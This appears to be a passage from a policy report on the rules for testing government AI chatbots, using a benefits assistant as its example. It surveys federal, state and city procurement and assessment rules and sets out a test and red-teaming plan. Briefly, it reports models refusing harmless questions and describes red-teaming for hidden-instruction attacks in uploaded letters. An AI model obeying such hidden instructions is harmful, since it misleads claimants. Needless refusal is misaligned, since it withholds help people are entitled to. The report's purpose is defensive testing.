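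The contract terms are better. The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) require the contractor to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of the system's output over time, and to give the state the metrics, methods and underlying output on request. They also let the state audit the output. None of OMB's four minimum requests is as useful. But California only reserves the right to add these provisions to a contract. The provisions also don't specify a metric, and the contractor may not know the benefit rules well enough to grade the answers. The unemployment office could solve these last two problems in its statement of work, for example by requiring the contractor to supply 500 randomly chosen answers every quarter for the office's own staff to grade.

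For moderate and high-risk uses, the manual also requires agencies to evaluate vendors' security, privacy and bias practices and to obtain documents on how the vendors developed and trained the system. These documents have the same limits as a system card.

### California's 2026 orders

Newsom's order of March 30, 2026 gave two departments 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications for companies that sell to the state. Companies would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order's list of subjects is not exhaustive, but it does not mention the accuracy of a product's answers.

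The order also calls for a pilot website or application that uses generative AI to guide Californians to government services by life event, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster. This is close to the plain version of the benefits assistant. The order sets the same 120-day period for development but adds no testing duty, so that duty has to come from the manual's clause. Four months is enough to build a chatbot on an existing model, but it leaves little time to collect realistic questions, grade the answers and fix what fails.

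Newsom signed another order on May 21 to prepare workers and businesses for disruption by AI. A September 30 order only sets "artificial intelligence" as the state's term for the technology. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the September order alongside new laws on workplaces, health care and labeling. None of the measures it describes requires an agency to test a chatbot before launch.

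### Orders in three other states

In January 2024, Washington Governor Jay Inslee signed Executive Order 24-01, which directed the state's technology agency, WaTech, to write guidelines on buying, using and monitoring generative AI. The guidelines had to include risk assessments for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The same month, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Order 30, which put in place standards that require a business case and approval for all AI. Both governors have since left office, and their successors can change or revoke the orders.

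In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro's Executive Order 2023-19 created a governing board for generative AI and set principles, including accuracy. The state then gave ChatGPT to 175 employees and published a report on the pilot in 2025. Employees estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes per day on the days they used it. That figure is useful for a statement of expected benefits, but it does not measure how many drafts contained errors or how long employees spent checking them.

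All three orders leave the details of testing to officials. This is reasonable, since a governor's staff are unlikely to know how many questions a chatbot test needs, but it means an agency can comply with an order long before anyone has settled the details.

### Statutes in New York, Connecticut, Maryland and Texas

New York has changed its law so often that an official could easily follow the wrong version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act ("legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government") on December 21, 2024 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 7543*, 2024). According to BillTrack50, the bill covered automated systems that agencies used for public assistance benefits or in ways that affected people's rights. It required meaningful human review. Agencies also had to complete an impact assessment every two years and before any material change, and send it to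 the governor and legislature.

Byte Back reported that Hochul signed amendments less than two months later, on February 14, 2025. The amendments shifted the law largely toward disclosing automated hiring tools and keeping an inventory of AI. Legislators then tried again with a bill on agencies' impact assessments, which passed the Senate that June, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07599* (2025).

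The assessment duty now appears in *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503*, which probably derives from that later bill, because both refer to automated decision-making "tools", whereas the 2024 Act referred to "systems". An assessment must include testing for "accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination". New York names more qualities than California does, and an agency can't complete an assessment without testing for them. Like California, New York doesn't specify how many cases to test or what score is needed to pass. A chatbot that only provides information may not count as a decision-making tool.

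Connecticut's Public Act 23-16, of 2023, has barred state agencies since February 1, 2024, from starting to use any AI system without an impact assessment. It also requires the state to publish an inventory of its AI systems. The assessment is meant to ensure that a system will not cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact (a disproportionate effect on a protected group). This aim does not include accuracy, so an assistant could pass even if it gave everyone the same wrong appeal deadline.

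Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 requires inventories and impact assessments for high-risk AI and leaves much of the definition of "high-risk" to the state's technology department. In Texas, Senate Bill 1964, passed in 2025, requires an assessment of the risks and limitations of AI that is meant to make a consequential decision or be a controlling factor in one. House Bill 149, passed the same year and in force since January 1, 2026, requires agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. A Texas agency must therefore identify its chatbot as AI, but probably need not assess the chatbot if it isn't meant to make or control consequential decisions.

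None of these orders or statutes expressly requires an agency to red-team its own chatbot. The entries below for Connecticut, Texas, Washington and Virginia give the terms as originally signed.

| | Who is bound | Trigger | Testing | Impact or risk assessment | Vendor disclosure | Review and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Executive agencies for testing, most state bodies for purchases | Generative AI | Performance, accuracy and relevance | Before contract award | Written notice that generative AI is involved | Technology department reviews higher risks; form confidential |
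| New York | State agencies | Automated decision-making tools | Accuracy, fairness, bias and discrimination | Yes, including before material changes | Agency must describe the algorithms and training data | 2024 Act sent assessments to the governor and legislature |
| Connecticut | State agencies | Any AI system | No separate test | Before use, on discrimination | Left to state policy | Agency assesses; public inventory |
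| Texas | State agencies and some vendors | AI that controls a consequential decision | Left to state standards | Risks, limitations and data practices | Vendor may have to do the assessment | Technology department on request; assessment confidential |
| Washington | Governor's agencies | High-risk generative AI | Left to guidelines | Before deployment | Vendor certifies its governance program | WaTech sets the guidelines |
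| Virginia | Executive agencies | Any AI | Left to standards | Business case | Standards cover risks from suppliers | Mandatory approval; disclaimer on AI output |

### What California's inventories reveal

California's risk forms are confidential, so outsiders have to rely mainly on a separate inventory. Assembly Bill 302, passed in 2023, requires the state's technology department to report every year on "high-risk automated decision systems", which assist or replace human discretion in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The risk form uses different criteria, so a chatbot that handles medical details but plays no part in such decisions could be rated high-risk on the form and be absent from the inventory.

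The California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2025) states that 197 agencies responded to the first inventory and none reported a high-risk system. An opinion article in CalMatters (2026) reports that the state answered a records request for the underlying data with one spreadsheet that had the word "no" beside each agency.

The second, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, one in development and one that an agency had abandoned, from four of the 182 agencies surveyed. Of the six in use, one looks for fraud in unemployment claims, three help the prison department assess people or respond to parole violations, the other two monitor students' exams and detect AI-written assignments, and none is a chatbot for the public. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk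 AI* (2026) pointed out that the six include systems the state had failed to report a year earlier.

CalMatters objected that the law depends entirely on agencies to report their own systems. The department interviewed agencies that reported a system, and six of them then withdrew their reports after deciding that their systems did not meet the definition. But these interviews can't reveal systems that agencies left out. The department would learn more by also interviewing a dozen agencies that answered "no".

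The entries are still the best published evidence of how California agencies check such systems. For a score that predicts whether a parolee will be arrested again, the prison department and the University of California, Irvine ran the calculation separately to check the automated version's accuracy. The department also periodically commissions independent validation studies of another tool. Both are good practices, but the entries give no error rates. Running a calculation twice also works best when the same facts always give the same score. It is less suited to chatbots, which may give different answers when nothing is wrong or repeat the same error, such as a wrong deadline.

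The abandoned system is the most relevant to this report. California State University customized a GPT, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to help identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications, but discontinued it at the proof-of-concept stage. The inventory does not include the reason. A short account of what the testers found would have helped other agencies considering the same idea.

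The reporting duty ends on January 1, 2029. A bill would have extended it to 2032, and one version would have exempted certain systems that verify eligibility for social services. CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026) shows that the legislature replaced the bill's entire text with rules on connected vehicles before passing it. The lost exemption sensibly let a system's answer count only if it confirmed eligibility and required a person to review every negative answer. That would have protected eligible people from wrongful refusal, but it would not have protected people from being approved by mistake and possibly having to repay the benefits later.

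### The benefits assistant in state hands

California's unemployment office would have to do more before launching the plain assistant than a federal agency probably would. It would have to assess the risk, consult the technology department, display a disclaimer and let people opt out and speak to a person. If it built the assistant through a proof of concept, it would also have to test for accuracy. For the eligibility version, a federal agency would have to do about as much, because that use is probably high-impact under the federal rules.

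Connecticut would require an assessment of all three versions, mainly for discrimination. New York and Texas would be most likely to cover the version that marks applications for a caseworker. In Texas, the argument would be about whether the mark was a controlling factor in the caseworker's decision. Federal officials have much the same argument about "a principal basis".

The error that misleads 100 people a year about their appeals could persist in any of these states. California's opt-out gives a claimant the best chance of catching it, because she can ask an employee to confirm the chatbot's answer, but she has to doubt the answer to think of asking.

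### Whether federal efforts reach state agencies

Since late 2025 the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws, but it has mostly left alone the rules that states set for their own agencies' use of AI. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous. It also directed officials to draft a federal statute that would override conflicting state laws, but not lawful state rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

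That exception applies only to the proposed statute and does not expressly restrict the task force or the funding conditions. Federal lawyers could therefore try to challenge California's testing clause, but they would have difficulty finding grounds, because the clause governs the state's use of its own systems and courts generally allow a state more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. An executive order also cannot repeal a state law. Funding conditions are a more realistic form of pressure, particularly on a benefits office that depends on federal grants.

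Under California's March 2026 order, the state's chief information security officer reviews any new federal decision to label a company a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the label improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. A federal office and a California office could then use the same kind of assistant on different models, and neither could rely on the other's test results.

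## City and county policies

A city or county that runs a benefits assistant writes most of its own rules, subject to state law. It usually has a policy on how employees may use generative AI and a review process for technology purchases, and some places also publish an inventory of the AI they use. Only the purchase review is likely to examine a public chatbot before launch, and the reviewers rely heavily on the vendor's own documentation.

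### Rules for employees

The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), which are typical, require employees to check AI-written text against several sources, keep private information out of any tool the city has not issued, and disclose text that comes entirely from AI. The *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) open with five similar rules, which include using approved tools such as Copilot Chat and not making deepfakes. Boston's interim guidelines of May 2023 and Seattle's policy of November 2023 also told employees to check the output, disclose the use of AI, and protect personal information.

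Cities had good reasons to start with rules for employee conduct. Their employees were using ChatGPT before their cities bought it for them, and San José published its first guidelines in July 2023, eleven months before its citywide AI policy took effect. Conduct rules require no budget or testers, and cities can enforce them through ordinary discipline. They also suit drafting, because an employee sees the text before anyone else does.

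San José wants several people to review any output that could alter someone's access to services before anyone acts on it. This does not suit the benefits assistant because a public chatbot leaves no time for review, which is also the problem with California's human verification rule. For chatbots, the city suggests a notice that the text "may contain errors" and is not an official source. The notice is accurate, but a claimant who reads it on the city's own website may not know where else to look. San Diego County has a similar problem because its policy commits it to human review of outputs.

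San Francisco's *GenAI Guidelines* (2025), the fuller version of the city's rules, tell employees to review, edit, fact-check, validate "and/or test" their output, as applicable. This instruction covers an employee's own output rather than products the city offers residents, though an official seeking money for testing could cite it.

### San José's purchase review

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires staff to put AI systems through a review, which the city's *AI Handbook* (2024) describes in seven steps. The review begins when a department asks to buy technology that includes AI. It can also begin when a vendor changes a product's functions or releases a new version, so it could catch a replacement model that California's risk form might miss.

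San José's digital privacy officer first rates the risk, mainly by asking whether people can opt out and how severe the harm could be. The handbook discusses a chatbot, built on ChatGPT, that tells residents how to apply for welfare programs. It doesn't settle whether the chatbot's risk is medium or high, but advises choosing the higher level when in doubt. The city would therefore probably give even the plain version of the benefits assistant a full review, whereas a federal agency might classify it as ordinary and not test it.

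None of the seven steps is a test, however, and none mentions red-teaming. The department completes an impact assessment form with questions about what could go wrong if the system is inaccurate and how the city can test it before use. A department could answer the second question by writing that the vendor will give a demonstration. The vendor completes a fact sheet. The reviewers can approve the assistant after reading the form and the fact sheet, without seeing any of its answers.

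San José gives independent reviewers more power than M-25-21 does. The city's privacy officer and Cybersecurity Office, which are both outside the department that wants the chatbot, can reject a proposal, whereas the independent reviewer in M-25-21 can only comment. A risky proposal may also need the city council's approval. After approval, the city publishes the impact form and the fact sheet, while California keeps its agencies' risk forms confidential.

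The department then reports once a year, usually in a page or two, on measures such as accuracy. The city must stop using a system that "ceases to provide a positive outcome", unless the chief information officer makes an exception. An assistant that misleads one claimant in 10,000 would pass that standard, because it helps nearly everyone else.

A review tied to purchasing also misses AI that a city gets without a formal purchase, because nobody tells the privacy officer about it. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), based on interviews with 18 employees in seven US cities, found that AI often reaches cities outside the conventional procurement process. For example, a department might accept a free trial, or a vendor might add a chatbot to software the city already uses.

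### Inventories, scoring and other cities

San Francisco tries to find such systems through Chapter 22J of its administrative code. According to the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*, departments and vendors must answer 22 standard questions about the AI in use, except for tools that serve only internal administration or cybersecurity. The benefits assistant would have to appear in the inventory. But the inventory covers AI already in use, so it cannot stop a launch. Like California's, it also depends on departments to declare their own systems.

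M-25-21 does not bind Washington, DC, but the city uses its purchasing rules to reward vendors that have evidence of accuracy. Under the DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook*, bidders submit a fact sheet with their technical proposal and describe how they measure accuracy and how much it varies. Officials score the technical proposal out of 75 points and the price out of 25.

Performance evaluation is one of five parts of one technical factor, so it may not count for much. If a buyer gives that factor 30 points out of 100 and divides them equally among the parts, a bidder with no test results would lose six points. A rival with excellent results would lose the same six points if it charged about 32% more. The handbook lets officials adjust the weights, and for a public chatbot they should make accuracy worth much more than six points.

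The City of Seattle's *CTO Policy Advisory Team on Generative AI Report* gave the city's chief technology officer outside advice on how city employees should acquire and use generative AI, including initial thoughts on categories of risk. Like the report, the resulting November 2023 policy was mostly about employees.

New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners wrong legal advice. The city's AI Action Plan promised model clauses for AI purchases by 2025, according to Sanchez-Graells in *More model contractual AI clauses*. An earlier local law, from 2022, required agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they used. The plan does not bind vendors, so city officials should check the current local laws and the city's standard contract before relying on the plan or the 2022 law.

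### The GovAI fact sheet

The fact sheet that San José and DC use comes from the GovAI Coalition, which San José's staff helped launch in November 2023 so that local governments would not each have to write their own AI rules. The coalition had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. More than 300 public organizations use the fact sheet, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

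Vendors must complete the form only if a buyer requires it, though those that join the coalition's registry pledge to complete it and keep it current. Coalition members can choose whether to adopt the form. Under San José's policy, the department in charge of a purchase must require technical documents when the privacy officer asks for them. Vendors that complete the form can still write very little in each box, because the coalition's checks focus on whether the form is complete.

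The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions. The ones below cover test results, known failures and updates. Both sets of answers about the benefits assistant are invented.

| Field | What it asks | A weak answer | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | What data the vendor tested with, and under what conditions | *A proprietary test set.* | *400 questions from two counties' call records, 80 of them in Spanish, each asked five times in May.* |
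| Performance metrics | The metrics, the current results, and how the user can monitor them | *Over 90% accuracy in internal testing.* | *Two caseworkers graded 2,000 answers. 1,934 were correct, 58 were incomplete and 8 could have cost a claimant money.* |
| Poor conditions | Limitations, kinds of error, and what makes errors more likely | *Depends on the use case.* | *Six of the 8 harmful answers concerned overpayments to someone who had died.* |
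| Update procedure | How often models change, whether the user can keep the old one, and what documents come with a new one | *We update regularly to improve the experience.* | *About twice a year. The city can compare both versions for 30 days, then must switch.* |
| Independent studies | Whether the vendor or an outsider has studied bias, accuracy or disparate impact, with methods and results | *Available on request.* | *A university tested last year's version; report attached. Nobody outside the company has tested this one.* |
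| Monitoring and reporting problems | How the vendor finds problems, and how the agency can report them | *Contact our support team.* | *We grade 200 random answers a month and send them to the city.* |

Suppose a small city with no testers expects 10,000 questions a year. It would learn from the weak answers that up to 1,000 replies a year might be wrong, but not whether they would misstate office hours or appeal deadlines. The useful answers suggest about 40 harmful replies a year, and a clerk could act on them by having a person handle every question about a deceased relative. The useful answers still would not show how the assistant handles the city's own manual.

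Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* includes a completed sample for an imaginary audio classifier, as does DC's handbook. The sample is a poor example, because a vendor that answered in the same way would tell a buyer very little. In it, the vendor reports testing "in X,Y,Z conditions" and gives three scores without explaining what would be good enough. To explain how agencies can flag problems, the vendor describes a web portal that shows the system's effect on transit performance, although an audio classifier presumably wouldn't affect transit.

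The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024) is meant to help buyers interpret such figures. It notes that many vendors rely on technical metrics such as ROUGE, which measures how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. An answer that matched the reference except for giving 30 days to appeal instead of 60 would get an almost perfect score.

### What vendors write

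Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 completed fact sheets in October 2025 and scored them with a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology. They also interviewed nine vendors and ten public officials. Sixteen sheets got the top score for explaining the product's purpose and limits. But 21 reported no performance results, and of those 21, 18 named or alluded to a metric without giving a number.

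The performance figures that vendors did provide were often hard to use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time needed to write reports, which may matter to a manager but does not measure the reports' accuracy. No vendor reported results on a public test dataset, so buyers could not compare two products even when both vendors gave figures.

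The interviews explain much of this. Completed sheets are public, and several vendors treated them as advertising. One vendor worried that competitors could obtain anything it wrote through a public records request. Others had built their products on a model such as GPT-4 and didn't know how its developer had trained it. These are fair reasons to withhold training methods or say little about training data, but much weaker reasons to withhold an error rate, because a vendor can test its finished product without the developer's help.

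Some officials still found the sheet useful for starting a conversation. One described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the question wasn't a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheet this way, along with audits, pilots or tests. They also advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone. This advice seems right. If a vendor writes "depends on the use case", the city should describe its use and ask for results.

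### Contract terms

The GovAI Coalition also has a template contract addendum, the Vendor Agreement. According to the coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), the addendum covers subjects including performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits, and requires the vendor to supply a fact sheet and keep it updated. The fact sheet is otherwise voluntary, but it becomes a contractual requirement when a city attaches the addendum.

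In July 2026, Everett, Washington, approved a two-year, $460,000 contract with similar terms. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires the company to give the city the means to monitor performance, to promptly report behavior that violates the requirements, and to open its records to audit at no extra cost. The contract's examples of metrics, such as false positive rates and mean squared error, mostly suit systems that sort cases or predict numbers. The useful example for a chatbot is "human judgment scores", which require people to read the answers.

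The terms on failures are stronger. The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms* count false information, or a near miss, as an "AI incident". At the city's request, the company must investigate an incident or immediately stop using the feature. It has 30 days after notice from the city to fix the problem, and must then show that the feature is ready to return or concede that it is unsuitable. Unlike the Energy Department, Everett does not need to show that an error is "repeated or systemic". The city still has to notice the error, and the contract's nine requirements for operating AI features do not include a test before launch.

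The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to require fact sheets from vendors before awarding them contracts. It cites MiDAS, a Michigan system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The $52 million contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent performance audits. A contract clause might have helped, but so would checking a small sample of the accusations. The system's false-positive rate was 93%, so a caseworker who checked 20 accusations would have expected to find about 18 or 19 false.

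### Shared templates and local tests

Shared templates are most valuable to governments with little bargaining power. Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* reports that coalition members at first struggled to get vendors to complete the fact sheet when they asked individually. A town of 20,000 people can now send the same form as San José, and a vendor can answer once for hundreds of customers. But that answer describes a general product, so each city still needs its own test.

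A local test takes less staff time than many officials probably expect. An employee who knows the benefit rules could write 100 questions and grade the answers in five hours, at three minutes each. The test would quickly reveal an outdated manual or a product that is wrong one time in ten, but it would almost never catch an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

Small cities would have trouble finding that kind of error even after launch. A city that receives 10,000 questions a year would have about one misled claimant a year, too few for any official to see a pattern. If 100 such cities used the same assistant, it would mislead about 100 people a year, as many as in the earlier example of a large agency, but their complaints would go to 100 different offices.

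*Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) argues that governments need performance benchmarks, including accuracy thresholds and error rates, because current standards are largely voluntary. Royall, who chaired one of the coalition's working groups, is right that a small city would learn more from a common benchmark than from another page of description from a vendor. Cities could share questions that test whether a chatbot accepts a false premise, obeys instructions hidden in a document or mishandles a mention of suicide. Each city would then only have to write questions about its local rules.

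The coalition's registry already lets agencies share their experiences with vendors. If members also pooled their graded answers and the errors residents reported, they could spot rare failures that no single member would recognize alone.

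## Building a test and red-teaming plan

None of the rules described so far specifies which questions an agency should put to its chatbot, so the testing team has to decide. The team works in a fixed order because each step depends on the one before. It lists the harms that matter, defines what counts as a failure, collects real enquiries, adds hard cases and runs every question several times. It then grades the answers, fixes the chatbot and tests it again on questions nobody has used before. Running a few thousand questions takes little effort, and nearly all the staff time goes into writing answer keys and grading.

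### Harms and failures

Testers should begin by asking the people who deal with the results of wrong advice, such as appeals staff, call center supervisors and legal aid lawyers, which mistakes have harmed claimants the most. Testers who begin by writing questions tend to write ones they can easily answer. For the version of the benefits assistant that tells people whether they seem eligible, the list of mistakes would probably include turning away an eligible person, misstating a deadline, revealing another claimant's details and giving a useless reply to someone who mentions suicide. The team should rank these mistakes by how much the person loses and how likely they are to notice the mistake.

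Someone who knows the benefit rules should then write an answer key for each question before anyone sees the assistant's answers. Without a key, graders tend to accept answers that sound reasonable. For example, an answer that gives the 60-day limit for appealing but omits the 10-day limit for keeping payments sounds correct, but the key should class it as harmful.

Omissions like this are easy to overlook, so it helps to give graders a separate box for them. ARIA, NIST's pilot program for evaluating AI applications, had a similar annotation category, which covered whether a user could perceive an answer as confident, persuasive or "non-forthcoming".

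### Real enquiries and hard cases

The everyday part of the test should be a random sample of last year's calls, emails and website searches, because staff who choose the questions will choose clear ones. Testers should keep the spelling mistakes and the muddled order of events, and remove only what identifies the person. People type differently from how they talk, so the sample should include fragments from the website's search box, such as "appeal late what now". Before anyone reads the sample, the team should set aside a random part of it and leave that part unread until the retest.

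Random selection of test questions lets the agency generalize from the assistant's score. AI 800-3, NIST's February 2026 report on statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions the set represents. If the assistant answers 282 of 300 questions acceptably, its score on that test is exactly 94%, but that figure is only an estimate of its accuracy on next year's million questions, and the agency should report it with a margin of error.

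A random sample will contain few of the situations that do the most damage, so the team has to add test questions that cover them. Some should be in other languages, and some should come from people in crisis, who may mention an eviction or a suicidal thought halfway through a question about forms. Others should quote last year's income limit or a letter the agency has since withdrawn. Some should contain a false premise, such as "Since I have 90 days to appeal, can I wait until after my surgery?" A good answer corrects the 90-day deadline before addressing the surgery. The team should report results on these hard cases separately, because including them in the everyday score would make the assistant look less reliable than it is in ordinary use.

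Ready-made safety benchmarks can supply some test questions, particularly on harms that vary little between settings, such as leaking private data or obeying a hostile instruction. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) warns that scores officials use for compliance or procurement must reflect the safety properties they are supposed to measure. For example, a high score for refusing to help with crime is not evidence that a system will state appeal deadlines correctly.

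### Asking the same question more than once

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much testers can miss when they ask a model each question only once. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three variations that change names, order or layout but keep the same task and difficulty. The researchers kept a question only if at least one screening model got it wrong, and kept a group only if at least three of four people solved its original. They then asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools.

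On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is expected because a single wrong answer fails the whole group. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would answer all 16 correctly in only about 61% of the groups. The models did better because their errors cluster in particular questions.

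Because the errors cluster on certain questions, testers can find those questions and repair whatever causes the errors. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A test that asks each question once will expose consistent errors on the questions it includes, but it will often miss intermittent ones. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in six, testers have a 40% chance of missing the problem in five tries and a 16% chance in ten.

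Asking each question once gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate. If the agency needed only that estimate, asking 1,500 different questions once would be better than asking 300 questions five times, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. But asking each question once doesn't show which correct answers the system might get wrong if asked again, and the agency needs to know this for questions about appeals and eligibility.

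The test plan should also include several wordings of each question. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the four-question groups where a model failed at all, it had trouble with only one variation and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. The models got that variation wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three wrong 11 times in total. A tester who had written only one of the other three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

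The researchers deliberately chose questions that models had failed, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% for consistency on groups without images and 64% to 89% on groups with images. The lower range matters to a benefits office if claimants can upload a photograph of a letter.

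Developers let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and less reasoning costs less. When Kelly and colleagues turned this setting from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. If an office tests the eligibility assistant on the high setting but launches it on the low one to save money, the test results do not show how the launched assistant will perform.

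### Graders make mistakes too

At three minutes each, 3,000 answers take one person 150 hours to grade, so many teams will want to use another LLM. *Humanity's First Exam* reports some of the few measurements of how well this works. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each answer with a reference answer or a list of criteria and returned a yes or a no. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from another company, then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible.

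That is a good result, but the review covered only answers that the grader had failed, so it could not find wrong answers that the grader had passed. For a benefits office, those are the dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 2,000 answers are harmful. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of the good answers, a caseworker has about 20 extra answers to read, which takes an hour. If it also misses one in five harmful answers, two of them pass without further review.

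Before relying on a model as grader, the agency can measure how often it misses errors. A caseworker takes 100 correct answers, changes one fact in each, such as 60 days to 90, and mixes them in with the other answers to be graded. If the grader catches 92 of the altered answers, it misses about 8% of errors of that kind. The planted errors should include omissions, which are probably harder to spot than wrong numbers.

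Agreement between graders is easier to measure than accuracy, but high agreement is not enough to show that either grader is right, because both can share the same misunderstanding. Kelly and colleagues had two models from different companies label the main cause of each failure, and the two chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.81. The models differed more on vaguer judgments, with one classing 40% of the failures as near misses and the other 32%.

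People who grade answers need an answer key as much as models do. When the researchers asked people to answer the 136 original questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer attributed every error to the person rather than the question. In the larger set these questions came from, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. Although these people were answering questions rather than grading, a caseworker who grades from memory can fall for a false premise in the same way.

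The key also needs a rule for hedged answers. An assistant that writes "I believe you have 90 days, but please confirm this" is still wrong if the deadline is different. Among the failures in the study, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, so a grader who forgives hedged errors would unintentionally favor one company's models over another's. Kelly and colleagues also counted refusals as failures because their questions were harmless, and a benefits office should do the same with legitimate questions.

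A model grader works best on narrow questions. It can answer "Does the answer give 60 days as the limit for an appeal?" much more consistently than "Is this a good answer?" Using a grader from a different developer than the assistant's model is sensible, since a model may grade its own mistakes too leniently.

### Repairing and retesting

When the assistant fails a test question, the team should find and fix the part that caused the error. The team should then rerun the question at least ten times, because an intermittent error can seem to disappear by chance.

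Passing the old questions proves little, however. If a developer adds "the deadline is 60 days" to the hidden instructions, the assistant will probably pass the question that exposed the error but may still fail when a claimant asks whether six weeks is too late. The team needs new questions on the same subject, which is why it sealed part of the sample. It should also rerun the questions that the assistant passed the first time. For example, an instruction to mention the 10-day limit in every answer about appeals could add it to answers about a type of appeal that doesn't have one.

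Once developers have seen a set of sealed questions, it no longer works as a fresh test, so an office that expects three rounds of repairs should seal three sets.

### What red-teaming adds

The test described so far estimates how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, while red-teaming shows only that a particular failure can happen. NIST makes a similar distinction in its ARIA report, where model testing uses a predefined set of prompts and red-teaming uses human testers who try to get past an application's guardrails.

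The two methods work best together because red-teaming alone can find a failure but can't measure how often it will occur. Suppose a red-teamer finds that the assistant fails every time a widow asks about her late husband's overpayment. The team can then search last year's enquiries for that situation. If it comes up once in 2,000 enquiries and the agency receives a million a year, about 500 people a year will get the wrong answer.

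NIST considers expert and public red-teamers complementary. Experts can imitate malicious users and find narrow, targeted harms, while members of the public can produce large amounts of data that reveal diffuse or systemic ones. For a benefits office, the most useful experts are probably appeals caseworkers and legal aid lawyers. They recognize wrong answers that a security specialist would accept, though security specialists are better at hiding instructions in an uploaded letter.

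Experts' intuition about which questions are difficult is a poor guide to where models will fail. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 kinds of task and found a correlation of −0.64 between their performance, so models tended to do worse on the tasks people found easier. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%, while the models averaged 98% on theirs. Red-teamers should therefore spend some time on questions that seem too simple to be worth asking.

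Few benefits offices and few of their contractors employ professional red-teamers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) observes that most people able to red-team at scale work for the AI labs. Companies that build products on the labs' models may be unable or unwilling to do their own red-teaming and may trust that the underlying model is safe enough.

Unlike either group, former claimants know how people in trouble phrase things and which replies would make them give up. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, raises the question of who gets to define problematic behavior. An official might pass a reply that a claimant would read as an accusation of fraud. The report also calls for red-teaming to look beyond systems that developers have already built. For the office, that could mean inviting claimants while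 it is still drawing up the list of harms.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, specialists built on examples from the public. The researchers began with widely shared social media posts in which users showed models failing at elementary tasks. They used these, with other material, to sort the failures into types and then wrote 321 original questions. Even so, of the 251 groups whose original questions people could solve, the researchers discarded 115 after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or other faults. A benefits office should expect some of its own trick questions to be faulty and have a second person check them before blaming the assistant.

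In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another LLM, writes a hostile or misleading prompt, examines the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. It can make thousands of attempts overnight, far more than a group of volunteers could, and it is good at rewording prompts. However, it has little information about local benefit rules, and a model usually has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, so that model's mistakes make the results less accurate. The most efficient approach is probably to have people find the first example of a failure and then have a program generate a few hundred variations.

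### NIST's guidance and whether it binds anyone

NIST has published much advice on testing and red-teaming, but none of it is compulsory in itself. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (January 2023) is "intended for voluntary use". According to a notice in the online edition, NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

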